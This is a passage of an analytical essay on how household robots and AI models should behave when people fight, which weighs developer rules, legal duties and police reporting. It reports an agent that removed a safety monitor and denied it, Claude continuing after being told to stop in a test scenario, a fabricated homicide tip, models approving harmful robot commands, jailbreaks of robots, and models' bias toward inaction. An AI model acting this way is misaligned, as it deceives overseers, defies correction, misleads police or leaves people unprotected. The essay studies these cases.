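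A shout of "Police!" or a badge on camera is therefore weak evidence that someone is an officer. Calling a local precinct is a better test. Cameron and Haskins report in *FBI Warns of Criminals Posing as ICE, Urges Agents to ID Themselves* that the FBI asked agencies to cooperate with civilians who want to check an officer's identity, including by letting them make such a call. A robot with a phone link could call while it watched, which a frightened person might find difficult. But the precinct may know nothing about another agency's operation, and the arrest may be over before anyone answers.

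Often the robot doesn't need to know whether someone is really a police officer. It can move back for a genuine officer or an impostor, and it should refuse to use force for either. The difference matters most when the robot is standing between a woman and masked men who say they are officers, because staying there obstructs an arrest if they are telling the truth, and moving aside helps them kidnap her if they are lying. They could probably push the robot aside anyway, so it should move, but tell a dispatcher at once where she is and what it can see.

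### When the owner is the attacker

An agent has much less reason to defer to its owner than to a police officer, because owners usually have neither police training nor a public mandate. But the owner may control the account, the voice commands, the recordings and the off switch.

Research on domestic abuse shows how people use such control. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues spoke to 39 survivors and 50 professionals who worked with them. Many abusers needed no hacking skills because they owned the devices or accounts, or could make their partners reveal the passwords. In *The New York Times* that year, Nellie Bowles described abuse through smart-home devices. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it, and the code for another's front door changed every day. Usually one partner had installed the system and knew the passwords. Disabling the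 system could be dangerous, because the abuser might notice and become more violent.

Ordinary account security does little about this. It keeps strangers out, but the abuser is the legitimate user.

In the kitchen, suppose A is holding the knife, owns the robot and is the aggressor. If the robot obeys A's order to hold B's arms, it becomes a second attacker. Now suppose B is the owner and the aggressor, and A took the knife from B in self-defence. B's order to "get that knife off her" sounds much more reasonable, but obeying it would disarm the victim. Obeying the owner protects the right person only if the owner is the victim, so ownership shouldn't affect whom the robot restrains.

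If the two people fighting both own the robot, each may order it to restrain the other. Obeying whoever registered first would be arbitrary, and a rule that favoured the latest order would be easy to exploit. A better rule would depend on what the order does to the other person.

| Order during a fight | Whose order counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Let go of me" | Anyone's, for their own body | A wrongly restrained victim needs a way out |
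| "Call for help" | Anyone's, and nobody else can cancel it | The person who objects may be the attacker |
| "Move away from us" | Anyone's, unless the other person asks it to stay | The robot may be shielding someone |
| "Hold him" or "Lock the door" | Nobody's | The robot may be trapping the victim |
| "Delete the recording" | Nobody's during the fight | It may be evidence |

These rules also have drawbacks. The robot would refuse to hold its owner's attacker, and an attacker could free himself from a robot that had rightly grabbed him. That would be a serious loss with a strong, reliable robot, but NEO couldn't hold a struggling adult for long anyway.

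The resident without an account may have no standing to give the robot orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's published description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, distinguishes principals, who can give the model instructions, from other people whose interests it should weigh. A household robot built on the same distinction would have to care about the safety of someone without an account, but would not have to obey her. That rule is sensible for setting the thermostat, but anyone threatened with a knife should be able to make the robot call for help.

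The recordings remain a danger after the fight, because the owner could use them to find out where his partner hid or whom she phoned. The robot's maker could lock footage of a fight so that neither resident can watch or delete it, and release it only through a legal process. The American Safe Connections Act of 2022 requires phone companies to separate a survivor's line from an abuser's shared contract on request. The maker could similarly give a survivor separate access, or cut off the robot's access to her, without asking the account holder.

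### Soldiers, protesters and rival authorities

Sometimes the dispute is over who has the right to give orders. Local police and federal agents may give a robot opposite orders, or a government may order soldiers to fire on protesters.

Askell and Carlsmith suggest judging such uses of power by their process, accountability and transparency. A fair election is a legitimate process, while fraud, coercion and getting around constitutional limits are not. Power is accountable if courts, elections or a free press can check it. Secrecy is often a warning sign. An order to shoot peaceful protesters would normally fail the process test, and if the government had also closed the courts and hidden who gave the order, it would fail all three. The tests are less helpful when local police and federal agents clash, because both usually have laws and courts behind them, so a robot has no good reason to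 help either against the other.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. A coup can fail because soldiers won't shoot and officials won't carry out orders. If obedient AI systems did that work, the people planning the coup would no longer need the soldiers and officials to cooperate. The document therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

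In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion using legal arguments. They argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially for governments, should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They call agents that will break the law for a principal "AI henchmen". Human officials may fear prison or a lawsuit, but a henchman would consider only the consequences for its principal. In one of their examples, a prison warden fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but if an AI system did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person and the state may be immune.

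The Lawfare proceedings give several reasons for preferring law to morality as a guide for AI. Democratic legislatures make laws, the authoritative texts are known, legal prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about them. But if a government legalised shooting protesters, a robot that only followed the law might go along with it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to keep supporting checks on power even if the law stops requiring them. Their approach is better under a dictatorship, but it relies more on the model's judgement.

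O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whose reading of the law an agent should follow. If it trusts its own reading, it may act on very unorthodox conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind governments never come before a court. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that concepts such as criminal intent don't transfer straightforwardly to AI. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build in legal compliance that lasts.

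### Can a robot judge legitimacy in seconds?

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly have in mind agents that work through a computer, which could look up statutes and even consult lawyers in hard cases. A robot beside a fight can't do much of that in time. It may see a mask or a missing badge, but can't tell whether a judge signed the warrant or whether anyone will investigate afterwards. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude often has limited context, can't always check claims or take time to reflect, and that someone may be deliberately deceiving it. They generally prefer that it raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own.

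Refusing is quicker because the robot only has to understand what it is being told to do. It can recognise "hold him down" as an order to use force without knowing who has the right to give it. American military law instead presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Unlike an army, a household can function without that presumption.

Refusal does more against a dictator than against a violent husband. A dictator needs soldiers to shoot protesters, so each soldier who refuses makes that harder. A man beating his wife only needs the robot to stay out of his way. The "many hands" argument is a good reason for a robot not to join an attack, but not a reason to ignore one. A robot that refuses to restrain anyone can still call for help and keep the door open for whoever wants to leave.

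Refusing halfway through can also do harm. Askell and Carlsmith compare this to a surgeon with doubts, who should decline to operate rather than stop partway. A robot that isn't prepared to keep shielding B when its owner objects should not step between A and B, because B may stop trying to escape once the robot is there.

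## What do AI developers tell their models to do?

Whether a robot would keep shielding B when its owner objects depends mainly on the companies that trained its model and built its body. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use these documents in training. Both companies wrote them mainly for models that answer questions and work on computers, so applying their rules to two people struggling over a knife takes some extrapolation.

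### Anthropic's limits on Claude

Anthropic published its current style of constitution for Claude in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company calls the document a crucial part of training but concedes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The constitution covers general-access models. Askell and Carlsmith note that Anthropic also has specialised models that don't fully fit it, so a Claude model built for household robots might follow different rules. The constitution would still cover a household robot that ran on a general-access Claude model.

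There are a few things Claude must never do, whatever anyone tells it, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. These "hard constraints" limit Claude's own actions and don't give it goals to pursue. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but no hard constraint requires it to stop one. The constraints can't conflict, because Claude can always satisfy all of them by staying passive. This design also avoids the danger that an AI with an absolute duty to prevent catastrophes might decide it had to deceive people or escape their control.

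None of the hard constraints deals with an ordinary assault. The robot would comply with them whether it stood still, called for help or stepped between A and B. It would have to decide using the rest of the constitution, which leaves more to judgement.

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. They distinguish this from stepping in to prevent harm that Claude hasn't been asked to deal with, and they expect the norms of Claude's role to limit such interventions considerably. In the earlier formula, this amounts to setting *w* above 1, though they don't say how far. They also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked. Pulling on an arm that is holding a knife is plainly such an action. Standing still could allow equally severe harm, but the rule covers only what Claude does.

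This doesn't make passivity always right. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they suggest imagining two newspaper reporters, one covering harm done by AI and the other covering AI that is needlessly unhelpful or preachy. The first could write about a robot that broke a victim's wrist, and the second about a robot that watched a stabbing. The test shows that both mistakes matter, but it doesn't help a robot decide which one to risk.

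Under the constitution, when someone's life is at risk, Claude should by default refer users to the emergency services or give them basic safety information, and a business that builds a product on Claude can't switch this off. But the rule covers only what Claude tells people, so a robot that followed it literally might advise A and B to ring the police while they were both holding the knife.

### Four reasons for caution

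Askell and Carlsmith prefer that Claude raise concerns rather than act drastically, and they want it to have a strong prior towards conventional, expected behaviour. They give four reasons for this caution, and these reasons fit some kinds of wrongdoing better than others.

Claude often lacks context, so it may not know of an innocent explanation for what it sees, or whether other people are already dealing with the problem. The first concern applies strongly in the kitchen, where the person with the knife may be the victim. The second applies much less, because at two in the morning the robot may be the only witness to the fight. By contrast, if Claude finds odd payments in a company's accounts, an auditor may already be investigating them.

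Claude may also have little chance to check claims or detect deception before it acts. The law doesn't require human rescuers in the same position to be certain before they act. Waiting does little harm when the suspected wrong is a false invoice, which can still be checked next week, but in a fight the delay may decide the outcome. The risk that B is lying is a good reason for the robot not to seize anyone on B's word alone, but it hardly justifies staying silent, since shouting "Put the knife down" would do little harm even if B were lying.

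The argument from scale is that many copies of Claude can repeat the same mistake, as in the earlier example of 100,000 robots that restrain 2,000 wrong people a year. An AI's actions may also carry a different institutional and legal weight from one person's. But inaction is repeated on the same scale. If each of those robots sees one serious fight a year and always stands still, and a warning or a barrier would have prevented a grave injury in 5 per cent of the fights, the rule leads to 5,000 preventable grave injuries a year. Those injuries would be harder to trace to the software than wrongful restraints, so the company would probably be slower to correct it.

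The last reason is that a chain of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion, which is a serious risk when the chain is long. A robot that has heard a couple quarrel every night for a week might reason that the man is dangerous, that he will attack tonight, and that it should lock him out before he does. This reason matters less when the robot can see him strangling her, because it needs very little reasoning to conclude that she is in danger.

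Together, these reasons make a strong case against Claude restraining either person on its own initiative, but a weak one against speaking or calling for help. The case against stepping between the two people falls in between, and is stronger if the robot is clumsy.

### Should force be left to the model's judgement?

Claude's constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It says rules make most sense where mistakes would be very harmful, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. All three conditions apply when a robot intervenes in a kitchen fight. The wrong grip can kill someone, models often confuse victims with aggressors, and an abuser who knows that the robot can be persuaded will try to persuade it. By the constitution's reasoning, a robot's use of force should probably follow a fixed rule that people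 can know in advance.

Anthropic could include a rule about when a machine may grab people in their own homes in the more specific guidelines that it gives Claude. It publishes some of these guidelines, but may use others mainly in training without publishing them widely. That is understandable for advice on how to use a piece of software, but secrecy would be much harder to defend for a rule about using force on people.

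The constitution ranks broad safety, meaning that Claude doesn't undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, above its other ethical aims. If a properly authorised person tells Claude to stop an action, it may object but shouldn't resist. Askell and Carlsmith add that this doesn't mean doing whatever an individual user wants. It is unclear whether the robot should obey an owner who shouts "Stop!" while it is shielding his victim. Treating him as part of the robot's oversight would let him remove her protection with one word, but excluding him would make the robot harder to switch off in the far more common case where it has made a mistake.

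### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which covers the GPT models in ChatGPT and in other companies' products. The company published the latest version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The Model Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

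The values give the robot reasons to consider B even if A owns it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, and the two people in the kitchen want opposite things. OpenAI also doesn't give its models a general mission to protect people. It treats benefiting humanity as its own goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026).

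Below its values, the Model Spec sets out a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions, describes five levels. Nobody can override "root" rules in a conversation. OpenAI sets the "system" rules at the next level. The lower three levels are rules that developers can change, rules that users can change explicitly, and guidelines that give way when the context makes it obvious that they should. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the Spec consists of defaults that can be changed, with firm limits only where people need protection. A robot company using GPT would count as a developer, so it could add its own rule about fights, as long as that rule didn't conflict with OpenAI's.

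OpenAI's chain of command works badly when two people are shouting. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level (OpenAI, 2025). If A and B are both users, the robot should apparently obey whoever gave the last instruction. If only A is a user, and the model receives B's voice as a microphone recording, B's words have no authority. The model can still treat them as information, so "He's going to kill me" should affect what it does. But if B told the robot "Let go of me", that wouldn't count as an order, although B has the best right to give it.

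### "Default to inaction"

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also told the model to "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. It had used the same words in February 2025, when it called the top level "platform" instead of "root".

Whether the rule still applies is less certain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, reviewed the latest changes and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the rule survived.

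When a chatbot's principles conflict, inaction is usually a sensible tie-breaker. If it declines to answer, little changes, and the user can ask somebody else. But a robot can affect a fight by staying still, since it may be blocking the kitchen door. The rule is also ambiguous once the robot has started to act. If it is already holding A's wrist when it notices that its principles conflict, inaction could mean holding on or letting go.

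The tie-breaker might rarely apply. OpenAI described its root-level rules as mostly prohibitive, and they included bans on directly causing people physical harm and on breaking the law. A robot can obey all the prohibitions at once by standing still, so root-level rules can conflict only if at least one of them requires it to do something.

One rule in the 2025 Spec came close to covering violent conflict. It said the model should not go out of its way to prevent harms unconnected with what it was doing, but should offer safety information and encourage people to seek help if it came across imminent danger. The Spec also told the model to make clear that it couldn't call the police itself. A robot could follow the rule on imminent danger by telling B to get out of the room, which wouldn't injure A, so the robot wouldn't have to choose between them.

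The tie-breaker would matter if the rule on imminent danger also required physical rescue. If the robot could save B only by hurting A, a tie-breaker that always required inaction would rule out the rescue, however strong the evidence against A. In the earlier formula, this is the same as making *w* infinite, which raises the threshold *w*/(1 + *w*) to 100 per cent. That is too strict for a strong and accurate robot watching a murder, though it may be about right for the household robots on sale in 2026.

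### Side effects and physical harm

The October 2026 version changed the rules on side effects, which are consequences of a task that the user didn't ask for. According to 日本時事新聞, the model now needs "explicit and specific permission" for side effects that would harm other people beyond what social norms allow. Suppose B's father is in the house and tells the robot to bring B out of the kitchen. If the robot has to shove A aside on the way, the shove is a side effect. On a literal reading, the robot should ask the father first, which could waste the few seconds that matter. It is also odd that the father could permit harm to A. He can reasonably approve expenses that he will have to pay, but a person can't normally consent to a shove on someone else's behalf.

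OpenAI also moved the side-effects rule from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he reports that he consulted Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, and its answer was that the change made no practical difference. He is more critical of a change in how OpenAI explains the purpose of root-level rules. The explanation now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. This may be reasonable for a chatbot, which can leak a medical record but can't physically attack anyone. It is the wrong change for a robot, and a company that puts GPT in one should restore the emphasis on preventing physical harm in its own rules.

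The red lines at the front of the document haven't changed. Under them, OpenAI's models should never be used to facilitate critical and severe harms, including acts of violence. The examples of such acts include genocide, torture and human trafficking, which are far more serious than most household fights, but the red lines would surely cover an order to pin down a victim while her husband stabs her.

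Under another new root-level rule, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if someone describes the task as a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. So a man can't fool his robot into being careless just by claiming that he and his partner are rehearsing a play. Mowshowitz points out that the rule should cover all of an action's effects, since it makes little sense to treat the side effects as real and the intended ones as imaginary.

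Like Anthropic, OpenAI puts human control above the model's own judgement. The new version tells GPT to cooperate when authorised people want to pause, correct or shut it down, because it can be confident and wrong. The risk of such a mistake is a good reason to let a technician stop a robot that has misread a fight. But OpenAI's rule has the same problem as Anthropic's when the person giving the order may be the attacker.

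### Easy examples and hard cases

Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is a solid document. His main criticism is that in many of its examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do when those considerations conflict. In one example that 日本時事新聞 describes, a user who once asked GPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse wants to order a chocolate fondant. Placing the order at once would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would apply that request too strictly. The right response is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception.

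Asking the user works very well when nothing happens until they reply. But if A is stabbing B, a robot can't wait to ask A whether this is a deliberate exception to his usual wishes. A more useful example would have a time limit and no safe option, and show which mistake OpenAI prefers the model to make. The kitchen case would work, with one version where the robot can see who is pulling whom back from the door and one where it can't.

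Mowshowitz also thinks that the two companies' approaches have moved further apart, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character. In an earlier review, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, he argued that a purely rule-based approach was doomed once models became capable enough, and listed conflicts between rules on the same level among his worries. That is a reasonable objection to using rules for everything, but it is weaker for deciding when a robot may grab someone, because the people in the house need to be able to predict what the robot will do.

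OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an earlier update, from August 2026, that added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". That guidance would have helped the woman who pressed the button on the Knightscope robot. In the kitchen, a robot with no phone connection should tell B so immediately.

### Asimov's law, without the second half

Google DeepMind has written rules specifically for robots. In 2024 its researchers described AutoRT, a system in which language models chose tasks for a fleet of office robots to practise. The researchers put a "robot constitution" in the models' instructions so that the models would reject unsuitable tasks. They based its first rules on the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow a human being to come to harm. AutoRT's version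 omits the part about inaction.

This omission is wise, because a robot that had to prevent all harm would have grounds to confiscate cigarettes, and in a fight it would have to act on any guess about who was in danger. But the omission also leaves the robot with no reason to help B. AutoRT's other rules also bar tasks that involve humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, so in the kitchen the robot would have to keep away from both people and the knife.

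Those rules suited robots that were collecting training data under human supervision. AutoRT's robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints grew too large, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight. But a home robot whose job is to help someone out of a chair can't avoid every task that involves humans. Its maker has to decide which kinds of contact to allow, and AutoRT's constitution doesn't help with that decision.

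Pierre Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tried to produce more detailed rules automatically in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They built a set of tests called ASIMOV, partly from hospital reports of real injuries. They then had models write constitutions from such material and amend the rules to deal with exceptions. The generated constitutions did better than human-written ones or none at all. In 84.3 per cent of cases, the best set-up agreed with human judgements about what a robot should do.

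Some of the same researchers then asked whether models could tell when to step in. For *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), they turned injury reports into realistic videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous. This is closer to what a household robot needs, because it tests timing as well as knowledge. But many dangers around the home are accidents, which have no aggressor. If a child is about to pull a pan of boiling water off the stove, the robot doesn't have to decide whose side it is on. A high score on accidents would therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle A and B.

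### Promises from the robot makers

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot companies, including Agility Robotics and Unitree, signed an open letter promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and look for technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. They said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

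The letter is about weapons, so an unarmed robot can hurt people without breaking the promise. Unitree, a signatory, advertised this ability in a 2026 film of a humanoid fighting off an intruder. The promise is also voluntary, and the letter set no penalty for breaking it. It is still worth having, because a robot with a gun could do far more damage by mistake than an unarmed one.

Figure, an American company developing humanoids for homes and factories, goes further. Its published master plan rules out military and defence work and "any roles that require inflicting harm on humans", which would stop the company from selling a robot bodyguard. The plan is less clear about what a laundry-folding robot should do if it finds its owner being strangled. Protecting the owner isn't part of the robot's role, so the plan neither permits nor forbids it.

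### Do models do what the documents ask?

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. According to Constantin, the company had reported a week before the October update that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI has also started to measure how well its models follow the document, using a set of tests described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

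Tests of models that control robots have found worse problems. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt, Rumaisa Azeem and colleagues asked several language models whether a robot should carry out harmful commands. Every model approved at least one command that could seriously hurt somebody. One model accepted that a robot could wave a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. Alexander Robey and colleagues showed in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) that people can also persuade a model to break its rules. Their method got three robot systems, including a Unitree robot dog, to attempt harmful tasks they were supposed to refuse. These were older models, and newer ones probably refuse more reliably, but an abuser with a robot at home could spend months trying different wordings.

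When nobody is giving orders, models seem to make the opposite mistake. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared how language models and 285 Americans responded to realistic moral dilemmas. People often judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than the people, and usually endorsed doing nothing. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so reversing the question could reverse their advice.

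A robot's model might therefore output "no" both to "Should I hold A's arm?" and to "Should I leave A alone?" Developers can check for this by phrasing every test question both ways. They should also avoid counting caution twice. If a company has already set the robot's threshold for acting at 80 per cent because it considers causing harm worse than allowing it, a model that leans towards inaction may in effect raise that threshold to 95 per cent.

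Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. Companies may have taught their models to decline when in doubt, which is usually harmless in a conversation. The dilemmas were written questions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so a current model in a robot may behave differently. If it behaves the same way, and also accepts harmful commands as readily as the models that Hundt and colleagues tested, the robot would leave B to fight alone, then help A as soon as A told it to.

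## When should an AI call the police?

Even a model that leans towards doing nothing could help B by calling the police. Calling seems safer than restraining A, because the robot doesn't have to touch anyone or work out who started the fight. It can just report that two adults are fighting over a knife. But AI companies and their models have already made serious mistakes about when to contact the police. In 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a user who went on to commit a mass shooting, and in 2026 an Anthropic model sent the police a tip about a murder it had no information about.

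### The account OpenAI didn't report

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, according to DW.

OpenAI banned the suspected Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. Its monitoring tools had flagged chats in which she described gun violence. Staff debated whether to contact Canadian police and decided not to, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). The company contacted police after the shooting, as the RCMP confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

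OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for a referral. The Standard quotes that threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", but eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* has "credible and imminent". Under the second wording, a detailed plan for an attack next year would not qualify, because it would not be imminent. Both versions require a plan, and a user may have one without typing it into a chatbot.

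Requiring imminent danger makes sense before a robot seizes somebody, because force is a last resort, but it makes less sense before a company reports somebody based on months of conversations. When an attack is still far off, the police or a doctor may have time to talk to the person and their family, and waiting until the danger is imminent gives up that time.

Banning the account achieved little, because Van Rootselaar opened another one, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her. The company had considered her dangerous enough to ban but had not warned anyone who might have stopped her. Nobody can know whether a report to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, since they would still have needed grounds to act.

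OpenAI changed its policy within weeks. According to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, the company wrote to the Canadian government that if it found the same account today, it would refer it to the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Seven families are suing OpenAI and Altman for negligence, according to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026). The province has filed its own lawsuit in California. If these cases succeed, AI companies will face a penalty they have mostly escaped so far for not reporting users. They may then report far too many people, because a needless report mostly harms the user rather than the company.

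### What companies may report, and what they must

In September 2026 British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Canadian privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security.

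American law is similar. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. Providers must report child sexual abuse material, but federal law imposes no general duty to report a planned attack. In the European Union, by contrast, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

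Most other large developers have kept discretion over whether to contact the authorities. Google and Meta, for example, have long reserved the right to do so when they believe somebody may die or suffer serious physical harm. Because these companies don't commit to reporting, users can't tell in advance what will trigger a report.

Psychotherapists faced this problem long before chatbots. In 1969 a student in Berkeley told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, which can mean warning her as well as calling the police.

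Many states later passed laws about such warnings. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent. This may be because patients stop confiding in therapists who have to report them, or because therapists avoid dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always makes people safer. A user who expects ChatGPT to report violent thoughts may share them with a chatbot that doesn't report them.

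### Should the model make the call itself?

At OpenAI, software flagged Van Rootselaar's chats and people decided what to do about them. Under the process the company described in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a small team reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and may refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Reviewers can compare a case with hundreds of others and take a day to think, and a court can question them afterwards.

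A robot watching a stabbing can't wait for a review team, so it needs some power to call for help itself, although Anthropic, for one, generally wants its models to be cautious about acting alone. But a model with this power may use it too freely, or refuse to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm, and a fictional version of the company's chief executive reviewed the evidence and told Claude to stop. Claude carried on and helped an employee blow the whistle.

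Researchers built that scenario to see how Claude would behave, so it can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Persistence would be valuable in the kitchen, where A may order the robot to hang up, but dangerous in a model that had misunderstood a company's accounts and kept writing to the police about them. A developer can separate these cases by letting a robot call an emergency line about violence it is witnessing and leaving suspicions about past or future crimes to human staff.

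### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed a mistake of the opposite kind in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During an automated test in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time. The page gave no description of the killer. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

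Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A list of prohibitions only covers what its author thought of, whereas most people wouldn't need to be told not to invent evidence about a murder.

The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (The Associated Press, 2026) quotes the department's statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, said it was changing its training, and built tools that blocked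 the behaviour in tests. It acknowledged that training alone isn't yet enough.

Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, and a better violence detector would not have prevented the tip, because there was no scene for the model to misread. A robot's emergency line therefore needs its own safeguards. The robot should be able to use it only when its sensors have recorded something, and should attach the recording and identify itself as a machine. Someone at the company should check every call the same day. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, argued that the disclosure also shows the need for independent verification, since outsiders learned about the tip only when Anthropic told them.

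### The same doorbell, different advice

A model may also give inconsistent advice about real scenes. In their doorbell-camera study, Jain, Calacci and Wilson asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether to call the police. People had already labelled each video with what happened, the time of day, and the person's sex and skin tone.

About 39 per cent of the videos showed a crime. The models nearly always answered that no crime was happening, or gave an ambiguous answer, yet they recommended calling the police for 20 to 45 per cent of the videos.

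The racial make-up of the neighbourhood affected the models' wording as well as their advice. They were more likely to use terms such as "delivery workers" in mostly white areas and terms such as "casing the property" elsewhere. The skin tone of the person in the video had no such effect, so a company that tested only for skin-tone bias might have concluded that its model was fair.

At least some newer models still raise false alarms. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, misjudged most of the peaceful clips in Baker and colleagues' tests. A developer should ask a model both of Jain and colleagues' questions about every test clip, and count it as an error if the model calls the police without stating a danger.

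### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a company's robots observe a million scenes, and 1,000 of them show real attacks. The detector catches 95 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless scenes. It raises 950 true alarms and 19,980 false ones, so only about 4.5 per cent of its alarms are real.

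In general, if a fraction *r* of scenes are attacks, and the detector catches a fraction *s* of attacks and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

*rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

| Situation | Scenes that are attacks | Attacks caught | Harmless scenes flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Detector never misses an attack | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
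| Detector flags far fewer harmless scenes | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| Robot checks only when somebody shouts for help | 1 in 10 | 95% | 2% | 84% |

With Qwen3-VL-8B's error rates, only about 1 alarm in 660 would be real. Catching every attack would barely improve that ratio, because the false alarms come from harmless scenes. The most effective change is to look for violence only when there is a reason to, such as a scream or a direct request, instead of scanning everything. Two people struggling over a knife are a very unusual scene, so false alarms are a much smaller problem for the robot in the kitchen than for a camera that watches a quiet hallway all year.

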